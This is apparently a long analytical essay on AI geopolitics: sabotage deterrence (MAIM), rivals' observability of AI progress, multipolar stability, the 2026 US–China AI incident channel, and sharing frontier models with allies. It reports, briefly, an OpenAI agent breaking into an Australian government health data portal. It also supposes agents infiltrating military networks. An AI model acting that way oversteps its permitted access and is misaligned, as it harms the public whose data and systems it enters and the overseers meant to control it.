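Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI research has no equivalent of a missile launch, a single event that everyone recognises. A developer can hand a little more of the work to AI every month, and no single month's change gives a rival a good reason to attack.

MIRI adds that full automation of AI research is about the latest point at which anyone could respond. Drawing the line earlier, at models that are merely capable of such research, would also be hard. A model that programs well enough to sell well is probably useful for AI research too. Even its developers can't say exactly how good it will become, because they can improve it considerably after training by building better tools around it.

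In their reply of September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threshold can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still restrain people. If talks failed to make a threshold clear, an early act of minor sabotage would show the target that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

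The comparison with the power grid is limited because a government that attacks a grid knows it has done so, whereas an American president might not know that a company in San Francisco had crossed a red line set by China. Vague laws, meanwhile, work partly because both sides accept the judge, and rival states have no such judge.

MIRI would put the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier models need. Rivals could see either fairly easily. But a lot of harmless AI relies on the same hardware, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. By Powell's logic, an early threshold is also harder to enforce, since a state would have to risk a war over a shift in power that was still distant and uncertain. A late threshold makes the danger clearer but may leave no time to act.

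### What rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) gives four reasons why states would struggle to follow each other's progress. First, chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they don't reveal better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1, which depended partly on such improvements, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Second, progress may come too fast for spies to report it in time. Third, the work is spread over many companies and sites. Fourth, spying is provocative, because an agent who can see how far a project has got may also be able to steal from it.

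Arnold thinks China has the easier task for now, since American laboratories are more open and their security is lax. The United States can learn a good deal from the models Chinese firms publish, but infiltrating those firms is probably harder. Each side would also have reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage.

In a hypothetical case where 5% of suspicious projects are recursions, and an intelligence service flags 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones, only 32% of its alarms are genuine. A government that knew this might still attack. If ignoring a recursion were five times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project, it would do better to attack whenever the probability of a recursion was above one in six. Attacking on each alarm would therefore be reasonable, even though about two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

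Arnold also fears a spiral, in which each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence and so wants to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. In their view, states would fear each other's projects anyway, and MAIM at least gives them a reason to allow inspections. They are partly right, because poor intelligence would make any race more dangerous. But MAIM also asks states to prepare attacks and to leave their own data centres exposed, which makes it easier to act on a false alarm.

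The inspections may also be hard to obtain. MIRI notes that the plan is circular, because a state is supposed to threaten sabotage to get inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets instead, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

### Would sabotage do enough damage?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild data centres, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. The model's weights may also survive, since copies are easy to store. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and that progress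 slowed but never stopped. There have been few such exercises, and they mainly show what the players believe about sabotage.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would from the sabotage itself, so it may as well continue.

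Suppose a project costs 1 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. It is worth attempting unless rivals have at least a 90% chance of stopping it. If the rivals would also inflict losses of 5 on the state for trying, a 40% chance is enough to deter it. Unreliable sabotage therefore has to be combined with punishment to deter a state, and MIRI warns that this would make MAIM far more likely to escalate.

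Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is unusually exposed to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could protect its data centres and chip supply only by diverting time and money from research. Even if it went ahead, its rivals would have slowed it down and learned that it would not be deterred.

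A better reply is that a saboteur may need only a delay. If the United States leads China by seven months, a seven-month delay could let China catch up. In practice China would gain less, because its developers learn from American models and would slow down too. Russia has no model near the frontier, so it would gain only time.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it.

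### Escalation

A threat of sabotage is believable only if the state making it would risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond with nuclear weapons to some very damaging attacks, even non-nuclear ones. China might decide that living with American superintelligence was less risky than provoking such a response. Washington might deter sabotage by promising severe retaliation and fortifying its data centres.

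Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that a state could misjudge a rival's progress and attack too early, and they called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to come to accept this view, much as they accepted mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a state with no hope of sabotaging or copying a rival's AI might start a preventive war, so having a series of smaller, escalating steps available is safer than having none.

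Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter even if the victim can't tell who did it, since a developer will still expect its project to fail. But they also want early sabotage to warn the victim that it has gone too far, and the victim can't tell from an anonymous attack whose threshold it has crossed or what it should do to avoid the next one. It might even take the sabotage for an accident. If the saboteur identifies itself, the victim will understand the warning but find it harder not to retaliate.

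Delaney has roughly estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

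### Races in which waiting is not safe

Nuclear deterrence gives states a reason to hold back, because a state that doesn't attack will usually survive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two states to deploy a powerful AI, in which holding back doesn't provide that safety. The winner takes the whole prize if the AI is safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

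Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the probability that the AI is safe, *D* the loss from a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deployment. The leader's expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − π)*D*. Both face the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

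With an 80% chance of safety, a loss of 100 from a catastrophe and a deployment cost of 4, each state prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than 5. But deploying is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is worth more than 30. If the prize is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 8 and the follower 20, so both race to deploy even though each would prefer that nobody did. Tan calls the range between 5 and 30 the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, the range would be 5 to 255.

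Fear of what the AI might do will not stop a state in such a race, but the threat of sabotage, which MAIM relies on, might. Tan's model leaves out sabotage, and the threat of it would add a loss that falls only on the leader. If the leader expected to lose 12 from sabotage, it would deploy only for a prize worth more than 20. The model also assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys straight away. A state that can sabotage its rival has a third option, which is to hold back and make sure the rival does too.

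Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. So threats of sabotage, like agreements, probably have a better chance of working before a race starts.

### When several states could act

The debate about MAIM mostly concerns the United States and China, but Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't compete in any other way. With several possible saboteurs, each would prefer that another take the risk, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma.

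Suppose *n* states would each gain *V* if at least one of them stopped a dangerous project, and a state loses *K* by acting. If they can't coordinate, each waits with a probability *q* that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. A state that acts gets *V* − *K*, while one that waits gets *V* unless all the others wait too, so the expected payoffs are equal when *q*^(*n*−1) = *K*/*V*. The probability that nobody acts is then *q*^*n*, or (*K*/*V*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

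The table gives the results when acting costs half of what success is worth to each state.

| Possible saboteurs | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 17% |

A leader is therefore more likely to get away with a bid for dominance if five states can sabotage it than if only two can. There is also a fair chance that several states will strike at once, and the victim could easily mistake this for a joint attack.

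Something similar happened in 1963, when the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb. It sounded out the Soviet Union, which had split with China and also opposed its getting the bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Even with Soviet support, fear of war with China might have been enough to stop Washington.

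The result depends heavily on how much a state would lose by acting. If it would lose only a tenth of what success is worth, the chance that nobody acts is 1% with two states and about 6% with five. Real states also differ, and if everyone knows that one of them has the most to lose from inaction and the best means of attack, the others will wait for it, and it will know that it has to act. Saboteurs with their own AI projects also don't all gain equally. If China stopped the leading American project, it might take the lead itself, and Russia would then have little reason to feel safer.

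More potential saboteurs can lead to too little sabotage when it is difficult or risky, but too much when it is easy and low-risk and states aren't sure whether a project is dangerous. If each state independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a recursion, and attacks whenever it makes that mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 19% with two states and 41% with five.

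### Sharing the off switch

Multi-sovereign deterrence would tackle both problems by letting a group of states decide together. Under one version, an international body would hold most of the world's frontier computing power at a few remote sites and develop AI there. A large enough minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off the hardware if they thought something dangerous was going on. Individual states would keep the option of a physical attack in case the body itself went wrong.

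States could vote at little risk instead of having to volunteer for a dangerous attack, and no single state could halt the work by mistake. The table assumes ten members, each with an independent 50% chance of noticing a real danger and 10% chance of raising a false alarm.

| Votes needed to switch off | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of stopping harmless work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 65% |
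| 3 | 95% | 7% |
| 6 | 38% | practically zero |

Letting about a third of the members switch off the hardware works well here, while a majority rule would miss most real dangers. But members of an alliance share intelligence and would often vote together. If four of the ten members belonged to one bloc, that bloc could switch off the hardware whenever it liked, perhaps over a trade dispute. The other members might then insist on a higher threshold.

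The leading powers also seem to have little reason to join. The United States would have to hand over control of most of its AI computing capacity, which is far larger than anyone else's. Smaller states could start such a body without the United States or China, but it would control little of the important computing capacity. The proposal also depends on frontier AI continuing to need a lot of hardware. If better algorithms let a state do dangerous work on a small number of hidden chips, a switch at the main sites would not stop that work.

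### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips, describe guarantees that would let states stop each other's projects without an attack. Each chip would contain an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders how the owner was using the chip, or block anything that broke agreed rules. This would partly solve Fearon's commitment problem, because a rising state could restrict what it could do later instead of merely promising to behave.

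Each chip might need an operating licence that expired unless rival blocs renewed it. Aarne and Petrie compare this mutual veto to a less explosive version of MAIM. They don't expect states to use the veto often, but it would give states that are behind leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. Alternatively, the chips could limit the size of models or the computing power used to train them. These limits would be easier to enforce, but algorithms would keep improving, and a state with more chips could improve its algorithms faster.

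Rival states would have to trust the chips. One way to make this possible is to give every device two processors, each made by a different bloc, and have the device shut down if their outputs disagree. Inspectors could also take random samples from the production line. If an enemy had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. Sampling is a useful check against secretly training a frontier model, which takes a great many chips, but it is almost useless against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to extract a model.

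A more basic problem with the veto is that a state running its military planning on chips that need a rival's licence could lose the use of them on the first day of a war. It would probably want some chips that need no licence for its armed forces, which would worry the rival. States would also have to account for the chips they already own, which lack the new processor.

Even guarantees that work well could fail near the end of a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides can see that neither is close to success. But once a lagging state can see that the leader is about to win, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He proposes sharing the prize, since a state that will get a good part of it has less reason to rush. With the numbers used above, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the prize for the leader to wait as long as is best for both.

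Few leading states would willingly offer that much. Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to prefer to promise only that its AI won't undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Checking such a promise over the long run could mean monitoring a country's entire research system, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries would threaten a rival's missiles. By the time such a discovery appeared, lagging states might be too weak to object. So they have reason to press for limits on AI itself while their economies and armed forces still give them some bargaining power.

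## Are three or more AI powers more stable than two?

It is hard for two governments to agree on limits to AI, and each additional power brings more fears and interests to the talks. But additional powers might also restrain one another. Since the 1960s, scholars of international relations have debated whether more powers make the world more stable, mainly in terms of armies and nuclear weapons.

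### The case for two

Kenneth Waltz argued in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964), and later in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. During the Cold War, the United States knew which state was its most dangerous rival, and knew that it would have to respond itself if the Soviet Union expanded. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union could each hope that another country would stop Hitler. Waltz thought that two powers tend to overreact, as the United States did in Vietnam, while several tend to miscalculate. He considered miscalculation worse because it is more likely to start a war between great powers.

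Two superpowers also depend less on their allies than several great powers do. When France left NATO's military command in 1966, the balance between the superpowers hardly changed. In 1914 Germany thought it needed Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally among the great powers, and followed it into the First World War.

The number of judgements that leaders have to get right grows quickly with the number of powers, because each power has to assess every other. Two powers make two assessments in total, three make six, and five make twenty. If each assessment has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one bad error is 19% with two powers, 47% with three and 88% with five.

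### The case for several

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in "Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability", also from 1964. When there are several powers, a state's opponent on one issue is often its partner on another, so the state has reasons not to push a quarrel too far. In the winter of 1912–13, for example, Britain and Germany were naval rivals but worked together at a conference in London to keep a war in the Balkans from spreading.

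Deutsch and Singer also argued that a government has limited attention to give its rivals. A quarrel turns into a war only after both sides have given it a good deal of attention, and a state with four rivals has less to spare for each. They applied similar reasoning to arms races. When there are only two powers, each must assume that every new weapon the other builds is meant for it, but when there are four, each might assume that only a third of a rival's new weapons are.

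| Powers | Pairs | Possible wars | Attention available for each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 25 | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 25% |

(The table counts every way of forming two opposing sides, with the remaining powers neutral, and assumes that each state divides its attention equally.)

Adding powers increases the number of pairs that could fight, which supports Waltz, but reduces the share of attention each state can give any other, which supports Deutsch and Singer. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly attention affects the risk of war. If each pair remained as likely to fight, five powers would have about ten times as many wars as two. If the risk for a pair fell in proportion to the attention each state gives the other, five powers would still have 2.5 times as many. But if the risk fell with the square of that attention, because a quarrel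 escalates only when both sides are focused on it, five powers would have about 40% fewer wars than two. Nobody has measured which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

Deutsch and Singer thought that even a system with several powers would eventually destroy itself, because over many decades great powers may conquer or absorb one another until only a few are left. But they expected a tense contest between two powers to break down sooner.

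### What the record of wars shows

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey carried out one of the best-known statistical tests in 1972. They measured how unequally the major powers shared population, industry and military strength at five-year intervals from 1820 to 1965, and compared this with the amount of war that followed. In the nineteenth century, the major powers fought less when strength was spread more evenly among them, but in the twentieth they fought less when a few of them held most of it.

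Jack Levy studied the years 1495 to 1975 and found that wars were more frequent when there were two leading powers but more severe when there were several. Ted Hopf (1991) compared Europe before and after 1521, by which time Charles V had combined the Habsburgs' Spanish and Austrian lands, leaving Europe with two leading powers. He found that the amount of war hardly changed, and thought that the balance between attack and defence mattered more than the number of powers.

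These studies rest on very few cases. There have been thousands of pairs of states but only a handful of periods with two great powers, and the best documented of these, the Cold War, was also the first in which both had nuclear weapons. Waltz himself later credited nuclear weapons with much of the peace. Even if neither superpower had had them, 44 years of peace between the two would not be strong evidence. If general wars broke out at random once every 50 years on average, about 41% of 44-year periods would have none.

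Results also depend on which countries researchers count as great powers. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so a data set that lists China as a great power includes a great-power war during the Cold War. Waltz counted only the United States and the Soviet Union, and by that count there was no such war.

### Why three is an awkward number

Waltz thought that three powers were especially unstable because any two could join forces against the third, divide what they took from it and leave a world of two powers. With four, the victim might find a partner. Randall Schweller used this idea to explain the start of the Second World War, treating the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany as the three powers. In August 1939 Stalin made a pact with Hitler, hoping that Germany, Britain and France would exhaust one another. But France soon collapsed, and Germany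 invaded the Soviet Union a year later.

A power that stays out of a war can gain a lot from it. If two powers with a strength of 100 each fight and both lose half, a third with a strength of 60 ends up the strongest. That gives the third power a reason to provoke a war between the other two, but it also gives those two a reason to avoid fighting each other.

Three powers also can't all meet a two-power standard like Britain's. Let their strengths be *A*, *B* and *C*. If *A* is at least *B* + *C*, and *B* is at least *A* + *C*, adding the two conditions gives

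*A* + *B* ≥ *A* + *B* + 2*C*

which is possible only if *C* is zero. So if even two of the three powers insist on such a margin, the third must have nothing.

If one of three powers wants to match the other two combined, and those two each want to equal it, their arms race has no natural end. Suppose each starts with 100 missiles. The first builds up to 200, the others do the same, and the first now needs 400. All three can at most be equal to one another, which leaves each with half the strength of the other two combined. Whether that is enough depends on how likely the other two are to act together.

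### Three nuclear powers without a treaty

The United States, Russia and China now face this problem with nuclear weapons. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without any caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to AP's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). China, which has never had a cap, has about 600 warheads, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) projects that it will have 1,000 by 2030.

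American strategists disagree about how the United States should respond to a second large nuclear rival. In 2022 the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich warned that three powers could not each match the combined arsenals of the other two. The next year a bipartisan commission set up by Congress concluded that the United States must prepare to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that its planned nuclear modernisation was not enough. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the same year that deterrence did not require the United States to outnumber its competitors combined.

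Much of this disagreement is about what the weapons are for. China has built about 320 new missile silos. If American planners want to be able to destroy them all, with two warheads assigned to each, they need 640 warheads, or 41% of what New START allowed, and they would still have to deal with Russia's forces. Every silo that either rival adds increases the requirement. But if the aim is only to be able to retaliate, rivals' numbers matter much less. With eight missile submarines at sea, each carrying around 80 warheads, the United States would have about 640 left after losing everything on land. That is about 320 warheads for each rival, all several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

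Sullivan's position therefore seems right so long as the submarines stay hidden and the United States is content to deter by threatening retaliation. All three powers can have a secure second strike at once, because one country's ability to retaliate doesn't reduce another's, but they can't all be able to disarm the other two.

Among three powers, a step that one takes against a rival also affects the other. China and Russia jointly condemned the American missile shield, Golden Dome, in May 2026, and the South China Morning Post described their statement as part of an effort to strengthen strategic coordination. Even if Washington sees the shield as protection against only one of them, both have to plan against it, which makes them more likely to work together.

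A treaty among the United States, Russia and China would need to set a ratio between their warhead stockpiles. If all three were limited to 600 warheads, the United States and Russia would have to give up about 85% of their stockpiles. An equal ceiling at the American level of about 3,700 would let China expand its stockpile to about six times its current size. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China insists that the other two make substantial cuts before it accepts limits.

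Unequal limits have worked for a time. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had wanted seven-tenths of the American total, but American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew it would settle for six-tenths. Japan also got a promise that the other two would not build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The arrangement lasted 14 years because battleships were easy to count. It ended in 1936, after Japan's navy had come to regard the ratio as an insult and a danger.

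The presidents of the three powers met for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. The three powers had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war, with Britain and France, in the *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (The White House, 2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

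### What AI adds

Only two of the three nuclear powers develop frontier AI, so the world doesn't yet have three AI powers. If a third appeared, agreeing on a ratio would be much harder than it was in 1922. Governments could count chips, but chip counts are a poor measure of a state's AI capability. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If two analysts agreed on how many chips a rival had but used opposite ends of that range, their estimates of its capability would differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two. A model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. A state that had deleted a banned model also could not prove that it had kept no copies.

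AI also weakens Deutsch and Singer's argument about arms races. A tank division on the Polish border is obviously meant for use in Europe, but a state can use a general-purpose model against any rival, so each rival may treat the whole capability as a threat to itself.

The same problem could make automated alerts spiral. Suppose that a worldwide network failure leads each power's warning system to raise its alert level by one step, and that each system then adds 0.4 of a step for every step it detects at each rival. With two powers, both alert levels settle about 1.7 steps above where they started. With three, they settle 5 steps above. With four, they keep rising until somebody intervenes. The increase would stay at 1.7 steps for any number of powers if each power's alert were divided evenly among its rivals and each system responded only to its own share, but a general alert isn't aimed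 at specific rivals, so it can't be divided this way.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, calls a war that starts this way a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010. That day the main American share index fell about 9%, largely within minutes, as automated trading programs reacted to one another, and then recovered most of the loss. Exchanges can halt all trading when prices fall too fast, but no one has the authority to halt three armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

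A third party can also start a crisis between two powers that don't want one. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and within three weeks the Soviet Union was threatening to send troops and the United States had put its forces on worldwide alert. Cold War strategists also worried about "catalytic" war, in which a third state deliberately provokes the superpowers into fighting. A small state in the 1960s would have found it hard to fake a Soviet nuclear attack, but a small state with a copied AI model might find it much easier to stage a cyberattack that looked Chinese, because hackers are hard to identify. The third party may not be a state. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal.

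Frequent releases of new models also make it harder for several powers to restrain a leader, because they need time to combine against it. France and Russia took about two and a half years, from 1891 to 1894, to complete their alliance against Germany, and Germany's strength did not change much in the meantime. A lead in AI may grow or vanish in a few months, so governments could still be negotiating an alliance against a state that no longer leads. Short leads are reassuring in that their holders have little time to exploit them, but a state that knows its lead will be short may feel it has to use it quickly.

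These changes mostly support Waltz's case for two powers. AI makes rivals harder to assess and gives governments less time to correct mistakes, and both problems get worse with every additional power. The only part of Deutsch and Singer's case that still holds is their point about cross-cutting interests. A third AI power that traded with both of the others, such as a united Europe, might well calm a crisis that the other two could not calm alone, but only because it had something to lose from a war between them.

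### Is ambiguity or speed the bigger danger?

Two chapters in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether AI powers would be safer if they developed AGI quickly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do or what they would tolerate. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years and would rather shorten that period, provided governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. AGI might then let rival governments simulate a crisis with shared methods and see how the other side was likely to interpret a move.

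Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners, and he notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. External testers who might once have had months with a model were getting days or weeks. He expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He warns that with AI the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, whereas Cold War governments had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces.

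The total risk of war depends on the yearly risk and the number of years. If a slow transition lasts 20 years with a 1% chance of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. A five-year transition is safer only if the yearly chance stays below about 4%. Kreps is therefore right if a transition that is four times as fast is less than four times as dangerous each year.

The Cold War offers less support for her view than it seems to. Uncertainty about Soviet missiles fell sharply after August 1960, when the United States began to photograph them from space. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missiles to between 10 and 25, and the next month a Pentagon official publicly described how far behind the Soviet Union was. The Cuban missile crisis came a year later. Some historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly because the Americans had exposed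 his weakness. Accurate information about its rivals makes a state less likely to start a war by mistake, but it may also lead a state to take more risks if it learns that it is losing.

Speed also hasn't brought clarity in 2026. Even AISI's experts failed to foresee that models released that year would defeat Zero Energy. Kreps argues for a fast and open race, but the current race is fast and fairly secret, since leading developers often hold back their best models. Slowing down in secret would not help much either. Brundage's proposals include common safety standards, independent audits and monitoring computing power, which would also reduce ambiguity. Governments need time to negotiate these measures, so his concern about pace seems more urgent than the concern about ambiguity.

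### The US–China channel

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI, though their first attempt went badly. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

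On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls were not part of it, which may have helped to avoid a repeat of 2024. Within a week the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, though they couldn't agree on what to call the subject. The White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI".

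By mid-November, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

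A channel is useful only if the other side believes what comes through it. Suppose that half of all serious incidents are accidents, that states report 80% of their accidents, and that they falsely report 20% of their deliberate attacks as accidents. An alert is then genuine 80% of the time. If states falsely report attacks as accidents at the same rate as they report real accidents, the figure drops to 50%, and the recipient learns nothing from the alert. To be convincing, a state might have to hand over logs or other technical evidence that it would often rather keep secret.

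A government may not answer a direct line even when it works. In 1962 American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages about Cuba, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. But in February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts have since improved. The World Journal's *與川習會同時 美中兩軍上海會晤* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November 2026 and that the two militaries discussed encounters at sea and in the air later that month.

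According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account says the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. It is also unclear whether a human would have to approve only the operation as a whole or every strike, which would give an officer approving 500 targets an hour about seven seconds for each.

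The two governments scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The talks have produced a warning procedure and a verbal understanding, neither of which limits what either side may build.

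The AI channel connects only Washington and Beijing, although Russia attended the nuclear summit and Kang reports that Xi proposed a crisis mechanism for all three powers there. Britain, France, India and the other nuclear states are also outside the channel. Five powers would need ten direct lines to connect every pair. If an agent running on a Chinese open-weight model got into Russia's missile warning network, a message from Beijing to Washington would not reassure Moscow.

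## Will a leading power share frontier AI with its allies?

Most countries outside the US–China channel get their frontier AI from American companies, so they depend on Washington for access to the models as well as for warning in a crisis. The US government can let its allies use the best models or keep those models at home. Sharing makes allies stronger, helps them protect networks that American forces also rely on, and gives them a reason to stay on the American side. But each new user adds another way for a model's abilities to leak, and once Washington has granted access, it can no longer use the offer of access as a bargaining tool.

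How much it gives away depends on the form of sharing.

| What the leader shares | What the ally can do with it | If the leader changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Use the model on the leader's terms | Access ends within hours |
| Weights, for use on the ally's own hardware | Adapt the model and run it in secret | The ally keeps a model that slowly goes out of date |
| Methods and staff | Build its own next model | The ally keeps what it has learned |

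The disputes of 2026 were about access over the internet. Sharing a model this way can increase the leader's bargaining power, because an ally that has come to rely on the model would lose a lot if the leader cut off access. One risk is that a careless partner might let an outsider use its account. If each partner had a 0.5% chance of such a breach in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be 23% with 52 partners and 63% with 200. Those are roughly the numbers of organisations with which Anthropic shared its Mythos models in April 2026 and after it expanded the programme in June.

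### Bombs and fighters

British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in Quebec in 1943. In August 1946 the McMahon Act banned Americans from passing nuclear weapons information to any other country. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec agreement when they voted on the act. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had confessed earlier that year to spying for the Soviet Union, which did not help Britain's case.

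Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Its scientists remembered much of what they had done at Los Alamos, so the American law against sharing nuclear information could slow them but not stop them. Britain also had a claim to half the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the United States needed. In January 1948 it let the Americans have the whole supply for two years, and gave up the veto it had won at Quebec over American use of the bomb. In return it got limited technical information. Talks on closer cooperation broke down in 1950, after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs.

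Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The launch of Sputnik a month before the second test had made the United States more eager to work with its allies on science. In 1958 Congress allowed the US government to share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" by themselves. Only Britain qualified, and the two countries signed an agreement that July.

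*AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article republished in The Straits Times, uses the British case to argue that control over a technology depends on whether others can develop it independently. The case is discouraging for weak allies, because the United States resumed sharing nuclear technology when Britain needed help least. The cut-off also did little to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, since Fuchs had already given it the design.

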